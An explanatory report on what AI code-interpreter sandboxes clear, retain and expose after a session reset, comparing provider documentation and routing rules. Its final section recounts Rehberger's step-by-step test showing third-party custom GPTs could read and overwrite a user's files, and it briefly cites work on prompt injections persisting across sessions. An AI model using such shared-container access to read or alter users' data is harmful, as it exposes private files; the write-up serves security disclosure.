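# Session Resets in AI Code Interpreters: What Is Cleared, What Can Survive and What Can Be Verified

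## What a code interpreter session holds and what a reset is meant to clear

A code interpreter lets a large language model write programs, run them and receive the output. Chat assistants and business software use it for arithmetic, data analysis, charts and file conversion. Usually nobody reviews the code before it runs, so it runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. When the work is over, the sandbox should either return to a clean starting state or be deleted. This matters because people put payroll files, contracts and medical records into sandboxes, and because the same machines serve many customers one after another.

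The provider is the company that runs the sandbox. The operator is the developer or company that builds an application on that sandbox, and the user is the person who uses the application and whose data enters the sandbox. Each operator is a tenant of the provider, meaning one of several customers who share its machines. One company can be both provider and operator. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs the chat application claude.ai and the sandboxes behind it.

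A session is the period during which successive pieces of code share one sandbox state, and the term also refers to the identifier for that period. A reset is any action meant to return a sandbox to a clean starting state. Resets range from clearing a few variables, through restarting the interpreter, to destroying the whole sandbox. Residual state is anything from an earlier session that a later session, another customer or the provider can still read or be affected by.

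### From the question to the sandbox and back

Suppose a payroll manager uploads a spreadsheet with the names, departments and salaries of 400 employees to a human-resources application, and asks for the median salary in each department, with a chart. The application passes the file and the question to the model, which writes a short Python script. The provider's software finds or starts a sandbox, places the spreadsheet on its disk, runs the script, and collects any printed text, error messages and files. The printed text goes back to the model, which corrects the script if it failed and otherwise writes an answer for the manager. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this loop as the most basic environment in which a model can act, and says that a surprising share of deployed agents are little more than this.

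Anthropic's *Code execution tool* runs the model's code and returns the results to the model on Anthropic's own servers, normally within a single request, so the operator never handles the code. Anthropic loads attached files into the sandbox in advance and bills the operator for the time, even if the model decides that the question needs no code. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* also automatically copies any file in the model's input into the sandbox.

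Sessions exist so that work doesn't have to be repeated. If a manager gets figures from a spreadsheet and then asks for the same figures without the directors, the interpreter doesn't need to load and tidy the spreadsheet again. The research system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) has an interpreter built on a persistent Jupyter kernel, a Python process that stays alive between one piece of code and the next. Its agent loads a dataset and defines a helper function once, then reuses both to test a refined hypothesis. This convenience also creates the privacy problem, because the data kept ready for the next question is the data that a reset has to remove.

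### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Providers isolate sandboxes in three common ways, which differ mainly in the kernel the sandboxed code interacts with. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices.

A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes the technique as giving each application its own virtualized view of the operating system. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can be enough for code to escape its container.

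A user-space kernel is a program that does the kernel's job for sandboxed code but runs on the host as an ordinary application. The best-known example is gVisor, an open-source project that reimplements the Linux system interface in the programming language Go. If sandboxed code requests its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table without passing the request to the host kernel.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and starts quickly to run one workload. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that Amazon Web Services built to run microVMs. A Firecracker microVM starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. The processor's virtualization hardware and a deliberately small control program separate the guest's kernel from the host's.

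Product terms do not follow these distinctions. OpenAI defines its containers as fully sandboxed virtual machines, while the container in which claude.ai runs code is a gVisor sandbox, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The kernel visible to the code is a better guide. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) checked the kernel version from inside five sandbox products. The product based on ordinary containers returned the host's exact version string, gVisor returned a synthetic one, and each of the three microVM products returned the version of its own guest kernel.

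The comparison assumes a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, and it explicitly excludes isolation between tenants. This scope is reasonable for a study of escapes, but an operator can't determine what a sandbox still contains when the next session begins from how hard it is to escape.

### Where the salaries come to rest

The manager has her chart and closes the window. The table lists the places that hold session state, from innermost to outermost, and what the salary task may have left in each.

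| Place | What it holds | What the salary task may leave there |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter variables | Values in the memory of the running Python process | The full table of 400 salaries; the medians |
| Running processes | Programs still at work, each with its own memory | A file converter that never exited, with rows still loaded |
| Files | The sandbox's own disk | The spreadsheet, the script, the chart, temporary copies |
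| Environment variables and credentials | Settings and keys that programs read | A token for the staff database, if the operator put one there |
| Mounted storage | Folders or volumes that exist outside the sandbox | A tidied copy saved to the operator's shared folder |
| The host's memory and disks | The physical machine underneath | Memory pages and disk blocks that held any of the above |
| The provider's copies | File stores, snapshots (saved copies of a sandbox), logs | The original upload, the downloadable chart, a saved copy of the idle sandbox |
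| The conversation | The text that the model receives at each turn | Ten rows that the script printed; a sentence naming the best-paid employee |

Changing the tool's version string may change whether a session keeps its variables between requests, even if the application's own code stays the same. In the basic current version of Anthropic's tool, the model saves Python code to a file and runs it with a shell command, so the variables vanish when the script ends and only files carry over to the next request. Later versions can also preserve the interpreter's variables for requests that reuse the sandbox.

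Anthropic gives each shell command a fresh output directory. When the command finishes, Anthropic copies the files at the top level of that directory to a separate file store, from which the operator can download them. The manager's chart is then in both the sandbox and the store, and the stored copy remains after the sandbox is gone, until somebody deletes it. The script, the spreadsheet and anything written to other directories remain only in the sandbox.

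Credentials need separate treatment because wiping them may come too late. If code has already sent a database token elsewhere, the token works until its issuer revokes it, however thoroughly the provider cleans the sandbox. Anthropic advises keeping credentials out of the sandbox. In its desktop product Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token of limited scope for that session, which can be revoked without affecting them. Cowork also uses mounted storage. The user picks a folder on her computer for the virtual machine to work in, and because the folder belongs to the host, it remains after the machine is gone, as the user would want.

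The host is harder to inspect from inside the sandbox. Agache and colleagues point out that code in a Linux container works directly with the host's file systems and its page cache, the memory where the kernel keeps recently used file contents. A microVM puts a second kernel between the code and the host, but that kernel's memory is still part of the host's memory, and its disk is stored as blocks on a physical device. Deleting the spreadsheet inside the sandbox removes the name programs use to find it, but what happens to its bytes depends on layers that the sandboxed code does not control.

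The conversation is stored outside the sandbox, but output from code run in the sandbox becomes part of it. Models often print the first rows of a table to check its columns. If those rows contain ten employees' salaries, the salaries become part of the text the model receives, and they remain there at the next turn even if the provider has destroyed the sandbox in between. They also pass through the memory of the machine that runs the model. In the serving systems examined in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), prompt text remained recoverable from memory after a request had finished, and could persist while the same process handled later requests from other tenants. The study attributed this to several stages of request handling each making their own copy of the prompt, and to the memory allocator reusing freed memory without first erasing it, rather than to a single programming error.

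Sitting in one of these places is not the same as having an effect. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), a study of malicious instructions that survive from one session to another, puts the difference formally. At step *t* of session *s*, let *P*<sub>s,t</sub> be all the state that can survive the session. The system loads only a part of it,

*p*<sub>s,t</sub> = Access<sub>s,t</sub>(*P*<sub>s,t</sub>),

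and only *p*<sub>s,t</sub> joins the user's request, the standing instructions and the session's own history in the text that the model sees. The tidied salary file in the shared folder belongs to *P* as soon as the script saves it, but it changes a later answer only if a later session opens it. For an attack on the model's behaviour, that second step is what counts. Confidentiality is less forgiving: the file is a problem as soon as the wrong person could open it, whether or not anybody has.

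### Separation, cleanliness and deletion

Descriptions of sandboxes often use the words "isolated" and "ephemeral", which do not distinguish three properties that a provider can deliver independently. Separation means that sessions running at the same time cannot read or alter one another. Cleanliness means that a session starts with nothing left over from earlier sessions. Deletion means that the provider keeps no copies of a session's data after the session ends.

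Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short functions for customers, strongly isolates functions from one another but does not clear a function's state between calls. Each function runs in a Firecracker microVM that handles one call at a time, and Lambda reuses both the microVM and the process inside it for the next call to the same function. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that sets a counter to zero when it loads and adds one at each call. Successive calls return rising numbers because nothing resets the counter.

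This is a design choice made for speed, and it does not leak data between Amazon's customers, since each slot serves only one function. But if an operator built the salary application on such a function and kept the loaded table in a global variable, the next user's call could read it. One of the operator's users would then see another user's payroll, even though Amazon's separation of tenants was intact. The gVisor project similarly advises running different customers' workloads in different sandboxes, because code that takes over a sandbox can reach whatever that sandbox can.

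The usual remedy is a new sandbox for every session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the cluster manager Kubernetes, recommends this because a sandbox that persists across users becomes a channel for contamination between sessions. It adds that single-session sandboxes are practical only if they can be obtained quickly. This is the reason for a warm pool, a stock of sandboxes or worker processes that the provider starts in advance. Sessions can still start clean as long as everything in the pool is unused.

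Starting a new sandbox doesn't necessarily delete the old one's data. Anthropic calls the file system behind claude.ai ephemeral, meaning "per-session", which describes only what the next session will find. For its developer tool, Anthropic starts a new sandbox for each request unless the operator passes back the identifier of an old one, but it retains sandbox data for up to 30 days. The next request can therefore begin with an empty disk while Anthropic still holds salary data from an earlier one, so the empty disk doesn't justify an operator's promise to users that nothing is stored.

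### Object reuse, the older form of the problem

This problem long predates language models. The National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide* traces it to penetration tests of shared computers between about 1969 and 1973, which found that systems typically did not clear a user's working memory (scratch space) at the end of a session. The next user to receive that memory also received its contents, often without wanting them. A curious or malicious user could request scratch space repeatedly and search it for something interesting, which the guide likens to going through the trash.

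The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (US Department of Defense, 1985) turned the lesson into a requirement called object reuse. Systems rated C2 or higher had to revoke all access to the information in a storage object before assigning that object to a new user. No information produced by an earlier user's actions could be available to the new user, even in encrypted form.

The requirement specified the result but not the method. A designer could clear storage when one user released it, clear it when the next user received it, or prevent users from reading anything they had not written themselves. If the system clears storage only on reallocation, old contents may stay in the pool of free storage for a long time, and the system must protect that pool in the meantime. The National Computer Security Center also warned that designers overlook some storage, such as processor registers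 that are new to a product, or a memory cache that still supplies parts of a file after its owner has deleted it. To avoid this, it recommended listing every object that users can see, identifying the storage underlying each one, and checking every routine that allocates or reclaims that storage. A provider could do the same with the table above.

The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, keep this idea under the name residual information protection. A product that meets the requirement makes any previous content of a resource unavailable, either when it allocates the resource or when it takes the resource back. "Unavailable" is weaker than "erased", because the old bytes can stay where they are if no one who receives the resource can read them. The standard has a separate family of requirements, information retention control, under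 which a product must "irreversibly and untraceably" delete every copy of specified data once it no longer needs them. Residual information protection corresponds to cleanliness between sessions, while information retention control comes close to deletion of the provider's copies, and a product can satisfy one without attempting the other.

Current US guidance is less clear about which residual data it covers. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST asks organizations to prevent unintended transfer of information through shared resources, which it also calls object reuse and residual information protection. It then excludes remanence, defined as the residual representation of data that has been nominally deleted. *NIST SP 800-171 Comment* (2023), a public submission to the institute, argues that this exclusion makes the control contradict itself, because leftover data on reused storage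 was the whole point when NIST first issued it in 2005 as "Information Remnants". The objection is reasonable, at least as a matter of drafting. The comment also makes a complaint more relevant to sandboxes. It says that object reuse is hard to assess, and that the only meaningful way to verify it in a component is a full analysis under the Common Criteria.

Even there, the requirements produce little evidence that a customer could later ask to see. For most functions, the Common Criteria list the events that a product should be able to record in its audit log. A product that lets users undo earlier operations, for example, should at a minimum be able to log each successful rollback. For residual information protection and information retention control, the entry is that no auditable events are foreseen.

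## What providers promise in writing

An operator can't inspect the machine on which its users' code ran, so most of what it knows about a reset comes from the provider's documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google all explain in their developer guides when a sandbox ends. They differ much more on what then happens to the data. OpenAI promises to discard it so that it can't be recovered. Google gives the sandbox's lifetime but doesn't say what happens to the data. AWS has described a thorough clean-up and a 30-day retention period on the same page. This documentation seldom carries a date, so the dates below are those of stored copies.

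### What ends a session

Most of these services rely on timers. An idle timer restarts with each use, so it measures how long the sandbox has gone unused. A lifetime timer runs from the moment the sandbox starts, regardless of use.

OpenAI uses an idle timer of 20 minutes (10 November 2026). Any operation on the container restarts the timer, including retrieving the container's record. If an operator's software checks every few minutes whether the payroll manager's container has expired, the checks will therefore keep it alive. One developer retrieved a container every five minutes to keep it alive and found that it still seemed to expire after about 24 hours (*What is the best practice for keeping containers alive?*, OpenAI developer forum, 17 February 2026). OpenAI's guide mentions no such limit. Nobody in the thread confirms this single, approximate observation, but it suggests that the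 20-minute timer may not be the only one.

AWS takes the opposite approach in AgentCore Code Interpreter, part of its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *StartCodeInterpreterSession* (17 June 2026), a session ends when its time is up, "regardless of ongoing activity". The limit is 15 minutes by default, and the operator can raise it to as much as eight hours.

In Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, Microsoft destroys a session that receives no requests for a period the operator chooses (15 May 2026). In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, a session lasts one hour by default, with an idle limit of 30 minutes (12 March 2026).

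According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution* (2 May 2026), a sandbox can last up to 14 days and keeps its memory from one piece of code to the next during that time. The operator can configure the lifetime, and the sample code in Google Cloud's Japanese quickstart, *Code Execution のクイックスタート* (20 January 2026), sets it to one hour.

Anthropic's developer tool (15 November 2026) has the most complicated schedule. After about five idle minutes, Anthropic checkpoints the container, saving a copy from which it can restart. A request with the right identifier restores the container at any time until 30 days after its creation. Every response also includes an `expires_at` time, but this is a shorter, rolling value, not the 30-day limit. An operator that shows it to users as the deletion time could be wrong by weeks.

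Suppose the manager's session starts at 11:50 on 1 March, she closes the window at 12:00, and nobody touches the sandbox again. With default settings, AWS ends the session at 12:05, OpenAI at 12:20 and Microsoft Foundry at 12:30. Anthropic checkpoints the container at about 12:05, but a request could bring back the spreadsheet until 31 March. On Google's service, the loaded table could stay in memory until 15 March. On Azure, the timing depends on the idle period, which the operator probably chose without considering payroll data.

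### What an operator can end or delete early

An operator that doesn't want to wait for a session to time out can stop the session or delete the interpreter, the configured tool under which sessions run. AWS's *StopCodeInterpreterSession* (30 April 2026) documents a command that ends a session immediately, releases its resources and prevents it from being restarted. AWS's *Stopping a AgentCore Code Interpreter session* (12 April 2026) gives two reasons to use the command, freeing resources and avoiding unnecessary charges, but does not list protecting data as a reason. AWS's *Deleting an AgentCore Code Interpreter* (27 May 2026) describes deletion as permanently removing the interpreter and its configuration, and says to stop any active sessions first.

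Google Cloud's *Code Execution troubleshooting* (22 July 2026) shows, in its advice on failed deletions, that the operator can delete a sandbox by name. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* (15 May 2026) lists commands for running code and for uploading, downloading, inspecting and listing files, but none for deleting a file or a session. On Azure, the operator can run code that deletes an uploaded spreadsheet or wait for the session to end.

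Foundry's clean-up instructions are easy to misread because they leave out the sandbox. Microsoft advises developers to delete the agent version, the conversation and the uploaded files when they have finished. Its own Python example requests a chart, deletes the agent version under a comment about cleaning up resources, and then downloads the chart from the container. A developer who copied this code for the salary application would have deleted the agent version while the container still held the results.

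The table brings these terms together.

| Service and date of text | What ends a session | After how long | What happens to the data | What the provider keeps | Who can trigger deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Code Interpreter, 10 Nov 2026 | Lack of use | 20 minutes; any container operation restarts the clock | "Discarded from our systems and not recoverable" | A snapshot of the container's metadata | The operator, for single files; the timer, for the rest |
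| Anthropic developer tool, 15 Nov 2026 | Age of the container | 30 days from creation; checkpoint after about 5 idle minutes | Retention for a limited period | Container data for up to 30 days; captured output files until somebody deletes them | The operator, for captured files; no command given for containers |
| Anthropic claude.ai, 27 May 2026 | End of the session | Not stated | The file system is "ephemeral (per-session)" | Not stated | Not stated |
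| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter, 18 Sept 2025 to 17 June 2026 | Age of the session, or a stop command | 15 minutes by default, 8 hours at most | AWS cleans it up, terminates the microVM and sanitizes its memory | "Session data" for 30 days | The operator can stop a session; no command given for its data |
| Microsoft Azure dynamic sessions, 15 May 2026 | Lack of requests | An idle period that the operator sets | Azure destroys the session; nothing further on data | Not stated | No command listed |
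| Microsoft Foundry, 12 Mar 2026 | Age or lack of use | 1 hour in total, 30 minutes idle | Not stated | Not stated | The operator, for agent versions, conversations and uploads |
| Google Cloud Agent Engine Code Execution, 2 May 2026 | Age of the sandbox | Up to 14 days, configurable | Not stated | Not stated | The operator can delete a sandbox |

### Four promises that sound alike

The providers' statements come down to four promises, and a provider can make any of them without the others:

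- **Unusable:** a request that names the old session fails.
- **Destroyed:** the provider shuts down the process or virtual machine that ran the code.
- **Erased:** the provider no longer holds the session's contents.
- **Unreadable by others:** no other tenant can reach whatever remains.

Nearly every provider that documents an expiry promises that the session becomes unusable. OpenAI's expired containers can't return to an active state, AWS's stopped sessions can't restart, and Anthropic returns an error to any request that names an expired container. An operator can test this promise in seconds by sending such a request. The test shows only that the provider's management software, usually called the control plane, refuses the identifier, and files from the session, such as a spreadsheet, could still be on a disk.

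A provider that promises destruction is describing what happens to the machine. AWS writes that it terminates the microVM. One Microsoft guide for Azure says an idle session is "automatically destroyed", while the other says it is "stopped". The difference could matter a great deal, because a stopped virtual machine may only be paused with its disk intact, but Microsoft defines neither term.

A provider can also destroy the environment while keeping the session usable, as AWS does in AgentCore Runtime, the related service that runs whole agents. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* (21 May 2026) explains that, by default, the microVM ends after 15 idle minutes or eight hours, but the session's identifier remains valid, and the next request that uses it starts a new microVM. If the operator has configured persistent session storage, the new microVM has the old files.

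Only OpenAI explicitly promises erasure. Its "not recoverable" could mean just that customers can't get the data back, but "discarded from our systems" suggests that OpenAI can't either. Anthropic's retention limit implies erasure, since data that it keeps for up to 30 days should be gone afterwards. This is less emphatic than OpenAI's wording, but it does set a time limit. AWS's "cleaned up" is probably also a promise of erasure, but it could describe anything from overwriting a disk to removing an entry from a list.

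Providers' most common promise, and usually their firmest, is that others can't read the data. AWS guarantees that one user's session can't reach another's, Anthropic advertises full isolation between containers, and Microsoft isolates each Azure session with Hyper-V, its virtualization software. These promises cover the separation between sessions, but the operator decides who can use each session. AWS says that AgentCore Runtime does not enforce which users are matched to which sessions. Microsoft warns that all users of an Azure session can access anything in it, including environment variables.

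In its article on containing Claude, Anthropic describes claude.ai's file system as "ephemeral (per-session)" and says there is no persistent workspace. The passage is about limiting the damage an agent can do, and it presents the missing workspace as a drawback that limits what Claude can achieve for the user. By "ephemeral", Anthropic promises a clean start here, but the term doesn't specify whether or how long data is retained after a session. The developer tool's 30-day period doesn't automatically apply to claude.ai.

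### Sanitized memory and thirty days of session data

AWS's *Session management* (18 September 2025), written when AgentCore was still a preview release, contains the strongest claim in any of these guides. It says that when a session is complete, AWS terminates the microVM and sanitizes its memory, "thereby eliminating any risk of cross-session data leakage". An operator could easily rely on this to tell its users that their payroll files are gone.

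In that sentence, AWS says it eliminates the risk of data leaking from one session into another, but it doesn't promise to erase the data. The sentence also covers only the microVM's memory, whereas the manager's spreadsheet was on its disk as well. For files, AWS says more vaguely that it cleans up the data at termination. The same document sets a 30-day retention period for "the session data", a phrase it doesn't define.

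The two statements are compatible if "session data" means records about the session. AWS does keep such records, since *ListCodeInterpreterSessions* (18 September 2025) lets an operator list ended sessions with their names, identifiers, status and times. Thirty days would be an ordinary time to keep such a list. *Data encryption* (11 July 2026) adds that AgentCore stores data at rest in two general AWS services, the database DynamoDB and the file store S3. Both are outside the microVM, so sanitizing its memory doesn't affect them. The page doesn't specify which session data, if any, they hold.

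The other reading is that "session data" includes files and results. This has some support in AWS's May 2026 description of AgentCore Runtime, where AWS says it sanitizes memory "to remove all session data". There the phrase can only mean the memory's contents.

The records interpretation seems more likely, because AWS would need a separate reason to copy files elsewhere before destroying each microVM. The 30-day sentence may also be boilerplate, because it appears word for word in the 18 September 2025 version of AWS's *Session management* for AgentCore's browser tool, along with the passage on sanitized memory. But this is guesswork about an undefined phrase. AWS's 2026 reference pages for starting, stopping and querying code interpreter sessions neither repeat the 30-day period nor withdraw it. An operator with contractual duties towards its users should ask AWS what the phrase covers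 and assume it includes files until AWS answers.

Under Anthropic's guide, files can become unavailable to a session without being erased. Anthropic sometimes pauses a long piece of work and expects the operator to send it back to be continued. If the operator leaves out the container's identifier, Anthropic warns, the work resumes in a new container and files from earlier in the turn "are lost". The old container still exists under its old identifier, however, and Anthropic's rules allow a request to restore it for up to 30 days after its creation. A spreadsheet uploaded by mistake could therefore still be recovered during that time.

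### Zero data retention

Some providers offer business customers zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the customer's inputs and outputs after returning a response. Customers with confidential data often choose a provider for this reason, and may assume that zero data retention covers every feature they switch on.

Anthropic lists code execution as ineligible for zero data retention because container data is kept for 30 days. It also lists the tool as ineligible under HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. A hospital's software supplier could therefore have terms that suit ordinary conversations with Claude but don't cover the data processed when Claude runs code to analyse a spreadsheet.

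It could even do so without choosing the tool. The current versions of Anthropic's web search and web page retrieval tools filter their results by running code in a sandbox that Anthropic starts automatically. Anthropic's retention rule applies to all data processed in the container environment, which on a plain reading includes this filtering.

OpenAI's guide mentions zero data retention but doesn't explain how it applies to containers. A container that persists for 20 idle minutes must hold data after the response is sent, so an operator with a zero data retention arrangement needs to know whether OpenAI treats that period as an exception. AWS, Microsoft and Google don't mention zero data retention in their guides to these sandboxes.

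### Gaps in the documentation

None of the providers explains how it erases a session's files. A provider might overwrite them, destroy an encryption key, or return the storage to a free pool and rely on nobody reading it before new data overwrites it. In the last case, the *Object Reuse Guide*'s warning about old contents in free storage would apply. At least at AWS, customers can't make the files unreadable themselves by encrypting a session with their own key and later withdrawing the key, because the list of AgentCore resources that accept customer-managed keys includes memories and gateways but not code interpreter sessions.

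The guides also omit the time between expiry and erasure. OpenAI says it "will" discard the data when a container expires, which could mean within a second or after a nightly job. Anthropic gives an outer limit of 30 days but doesn't state when the count starts. If it starts when the container is created, retention ends when the container expires. If it starts when the container was last used, Anthropic could hold data from a container restored on day 29 until day 59. None of the guides to these interpreters mention backups, which many companies keep on a separate schedule.

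AWS is more exact about a separate product, the AWS MCP Server, which carries out AWS commands on a customer's behalf and stores files temporarily while it works, partly on AgentCore Runtime. AWS (26 June 2026) commits to encrypting those files at rest, destroying them when the platform reclaims the storage, and keeping them for no more than eight hours. It also says that no external interface or operator tooling can reach them. AWS does not explain how the files are destroyed, but a customer could write a privacy notice from these commitments. It gives no equivalent list for Code Interpreter, although the two products appear to share much of their infrastructure.

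No provider confirms that it has erased anything. When an operator stops an AWS session, the reply contains the interpreter's identifier, the session's identifier and the time of the last update. The operator can query the session afterwards. AWS's *GetCodeInterpreterSession* (1 May 2026) lists the possible statuses as READY and TERMINATED, but the description beside them lists ACTIVE, STOPPING and STOPPED. Neither set includes a status for erased data. Google's equivalent query shows whether a sandbox is running or stopped, and OpenAI's leftover metadata records a container's state at expiry. Microsoft provides lifecycle logs for session pools to customers who bring their own containers, but its ready-made code interpreter sessions send no session logs to its log service. All of these records come from the control plane, which can mark a session as terminated whether or not its files have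 been erased.

The guides name no remedy for data that survives a reset. Whether a customer can enforce any of the sentences quoted above depends on its contract with the provider, usually the service terms and a data-processing agreement, which governs how one company handles personal data for another. Of the documentation, AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* (27 May 2026) comes closest to assigning responsibility. It divides security duties between AWS and its customers. AWS is responsible for microVM isolation, the network infrastructure and patching the operating system's kernel. Customers are responsible for their agents' code, access rights and matching users to sessions. Neither list includes erasing session data.

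## How a request is matched to a sandbox

Software uses a routing rule to choose a sandbox for each request, usually by looking up an identifier. A new conversation gets a new sandbox only if that rule assigns one. When the payroll manager closes one conversation and opens another, her screen is blank, but no reset has taken place if her next question goes to the sandbox that still holds the salaries.

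### From identifier to running code

Microsoft's Azure dynamic sessions show the steps clearly. The operator sets up a session pool, which Microsoft keeps warm with a stock of unallocated sessions. A question from the manager then goes through these steps:

1. The operator's application decides which identifier belongs to the question. It sends the code to the pool with that identifier and an access token.
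2. Azure checks that the token entitles the application to use the pool.
3. Azure looks for a live session with that identifier.
4. If there is one, Azure forwards the code to it. If not, Azure takes an unused session from the stock, gives it the identifier and forwards the code there.
5. The session runs the code and returns the output.

In these steps, Azure authenticates the application but not the manager. Anyone with a valid token can create or open any session in the pool, so Microsoft tells operators never to give one to end users. Within the pool, the session identifier alone determines whose files the code can read.

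Azure normally allocates a new session without reporting it. If the manager's session expires over lunch and the application then sends the same identifier, her script runs in an empty sandbox and fails because the spreadsheet is missing. A misspelled identifier has the same effect. Neither case exposes any data. But if the application sends the identifier of someone else's live session, the code runs in that session without an error.

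Many people's data passes through this mechanism because the service powers Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Chu (2024) announced this in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*, when Microsoft made the service generally available in November 2024.

### Who chooses the identifier

On Azure, the operator can choose any string of 4 to 128 permitted characters as the identifier. Microsoft suggests the user's ID for a web application and the conversation's ID for a chatbot. If the operator uses the user's ID, all of the manager's conversations share one sandbox while it lasts, whereas the conversation's ID gives each conversation its own. Azure has no way to check which of these the operator intended.

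Vercel, another sandbox provider, also lets operators name sandboxes, and uses `user-alice` as an example. If that sandbox has timed out, the next command resumes it automatically. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* describes an alternative, still in preview, in which the operator explicitly creates, stops and deletes each sandbox.

OpenAI generates its own container identifiers and offers operators two modes. In explicit mode, the operator creates a container and includes its identifier in each request. In automatic mode, OpenAI reuses the container from an earlier code interpreter call in the model's context if that container is still active, and otherwise creates a new one.

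This works well as long as each history stays with one user, but an operator might let the manager share a conversation by copying its history into a colleague's account. If the copy includes the code interpreter call and the container is still active, then under OpenAI's rule, the colleague's next question would run in the manager's container. The colleague could then open the whole spreadsheet, even if they needed only the chart. OpenAI doesn't discuss this case, so an operator that copies histories should test it or explicitly create a new container for the recipient.

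Anthropic's developer tool has the most cautious default, reusing a container only if the request includes its identifier. An operator that forgets the identifier loses access to its files but doesn't expose them. The identifier works only within one workspace, a division of the operator's account. This should stop another Anthropic customer from using a leaked identifier, but it doesn't separate the operator's own users if they all share a workspace. Since a container can be restored for up to 30 days, an identifier saved under the wrong user's name could expose the spreadsheet weeks later.

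### Cloudflare's sandboxes and sessions

Cloudflare's *Session management* (24 August 2026) uses "session" more narrowly, to mean a command-line shell within a sandbox, which is the workspace of a user or task. Cloudflare compares sessions to terminal tabs. Each has its own working directory and environment variables, but all share the sandbox's files and processes. Cloudflare warns that sessions are "not a security boundary between users".

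The warning is necessary because a "session" in Azure is a whole isolated environment. A developer who moved an application from Azure to Cloudflare and gave each user a session in the same sandbox would remove the separation between users.

Deleting a Cloudflare session wouldn't remove the user's files in the salary application either, because files belong to the sandbox. In Cloudflare's example, a developer deletes a session and then sends a command to the same session name. The software recreates the session with default settings, so the environment variable set earlier is missing.

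Cloudflare's advice on credentials is less consistent. Cloudflare recommends separate sessions to keep an AI agent's keys away from the application the agent builds, but its *Sandbox security* warns that all code in a sandbox can read any value placed there, including environment variables. The warning is safer to follow, because separate sessions stop a program from inheriting a key by accident, but code written to search for the key can still find it.

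These sessions belong to version 0.x of Cloudflare's software development kit (SDK), the library operators use to control sandboxes. Cloudflare's *Sandbox SDK 1.0* announces the replacement, which has no sessions. Cloudflare had already decided to remove the default session, which carried settings from one command to the next, because it "confused agents" and caused bugs that were hard to trace. According to *Migrate from Sandbox SDK 0.x*, the old version receives fixes until 31 December 2026, but applications built on it will keep running after that. An operator that has mistaken sessions for a boundary between users could therefore keep running an application that relies on them to separate users.

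Without sessions, a request is matched to a sandbox by the sandbox's name. Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle* explains that, in the older SDK, the first request to use a name creates the sandbox. By default, its container stops after ten idle minutes and loses its files, and the next request with that name starts a new container. Reusing a name therefore gives access to earlier files only if the break was short enough that the container kept running.

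The name doesn't show who sent the request, so Cloudflare tells operators to authenticate the caller and derive the name from that identity. It says its how-to guides read the name from the web address only to keep the examples short. A developer who copied that shortcut into the salary application would let anyone choose another user's sandbox by editing the address.

Some products offer shared sandboxes as a feature. 21st.dev's *Agents SDK*, a toolkit for building agents, suggests separate threads within one sandbox for users who work at the same time. Each thread has its own conversation history, but all users share the files and environment. This suits a team working on one website but would be a serious mistake for payroll, and the separate histories would make the sharing hard for users to notice.

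The table shows how each rule could bring two users together.

| Routing rule | What happens without a live match | Operator's mistake that merges two users |
|---|---|---|
| Azure: a string that the operator chooses | Azure allocates a new session | Giving two users the same string |
| OpenAI, automatic mode: an earlier call in the model's context | OpenAI creates a new container | Copying one user's history into another user's conversation |
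| OpenAI, explicit mode: a container ID from OpenAI | The request fails | Storing one container ID for several users |
| Anthropic: a container ID, valid in one workspace | A request without an ID gets a new container; an expired ID causes an error | Saving a container ID under the wrong user |
| Cloudflare SDK 0.x: a sandbox name that the operator chooses | Cloudflare creates a sandbox or starts a fresh container | Reusing a name, or giving users separate sessions in one sandbox |

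### The shared container behind custom GPTs

Providers can also make routing mistakes. The best-documented case involves custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions and reference files and can publish for others. A user who opens a stranger's GPT sees a separate chat with its own name. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024), a study of attacks on custom GPTs, likewise describes the code as running in a virtual machine attached to the conversation.

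Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that ChatGPT used one container per user. All of a user's conversations shared it, including those with ChatGPT itself, the user's private GPTs and GPTs made by strangers. He reported this to OpenAI in early November 2023 and published it in early 2024 on his blog, Embrace The Red, as *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*.

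Anyone with access to custom GPTs could repeat his test:

1. Start an ordinary ChatGPT conversation and upload a test file.
2. Ask for the container's hostname, the name by which a computer identifies itself, and for a list of the files in `/mnt/data`, the folder for uploads.
3. Open a new conversation with a third party's GPT that has the code interpreter switched on.
4. Ask for the hostname and the file list again.

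Both conversations returned the same hostname and listed the test file. The matching hostname is useful evidence that they shared a container, because the file would also appear in both lists if OpenAI copied a user's files into each new container. Rehberger found that the third party's GPT could overwrite the files as well as read them.

A person who analysed their bank statements in ChatGPT and later tried a stranger's GPT would therefore have given that GPT access to the statements. The GPT could also have changed a figure in them, and a later analysis in ChatGPT would have used the altered figure. This risk is easy to overlook because the user would have no reason to distrust a file they had uploaded themselves.

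The fault also affected people who built GPTs. As soon as a GPT used the code interpreter, OpenAI copied the GPT's reference files into the user's shared container. *Opening A Pandora's Box* had already found that users could list and obtain such files by running a simple script. Rehberger showed that the user's other GPTs could read them too, even if the user had no interest in taking them.

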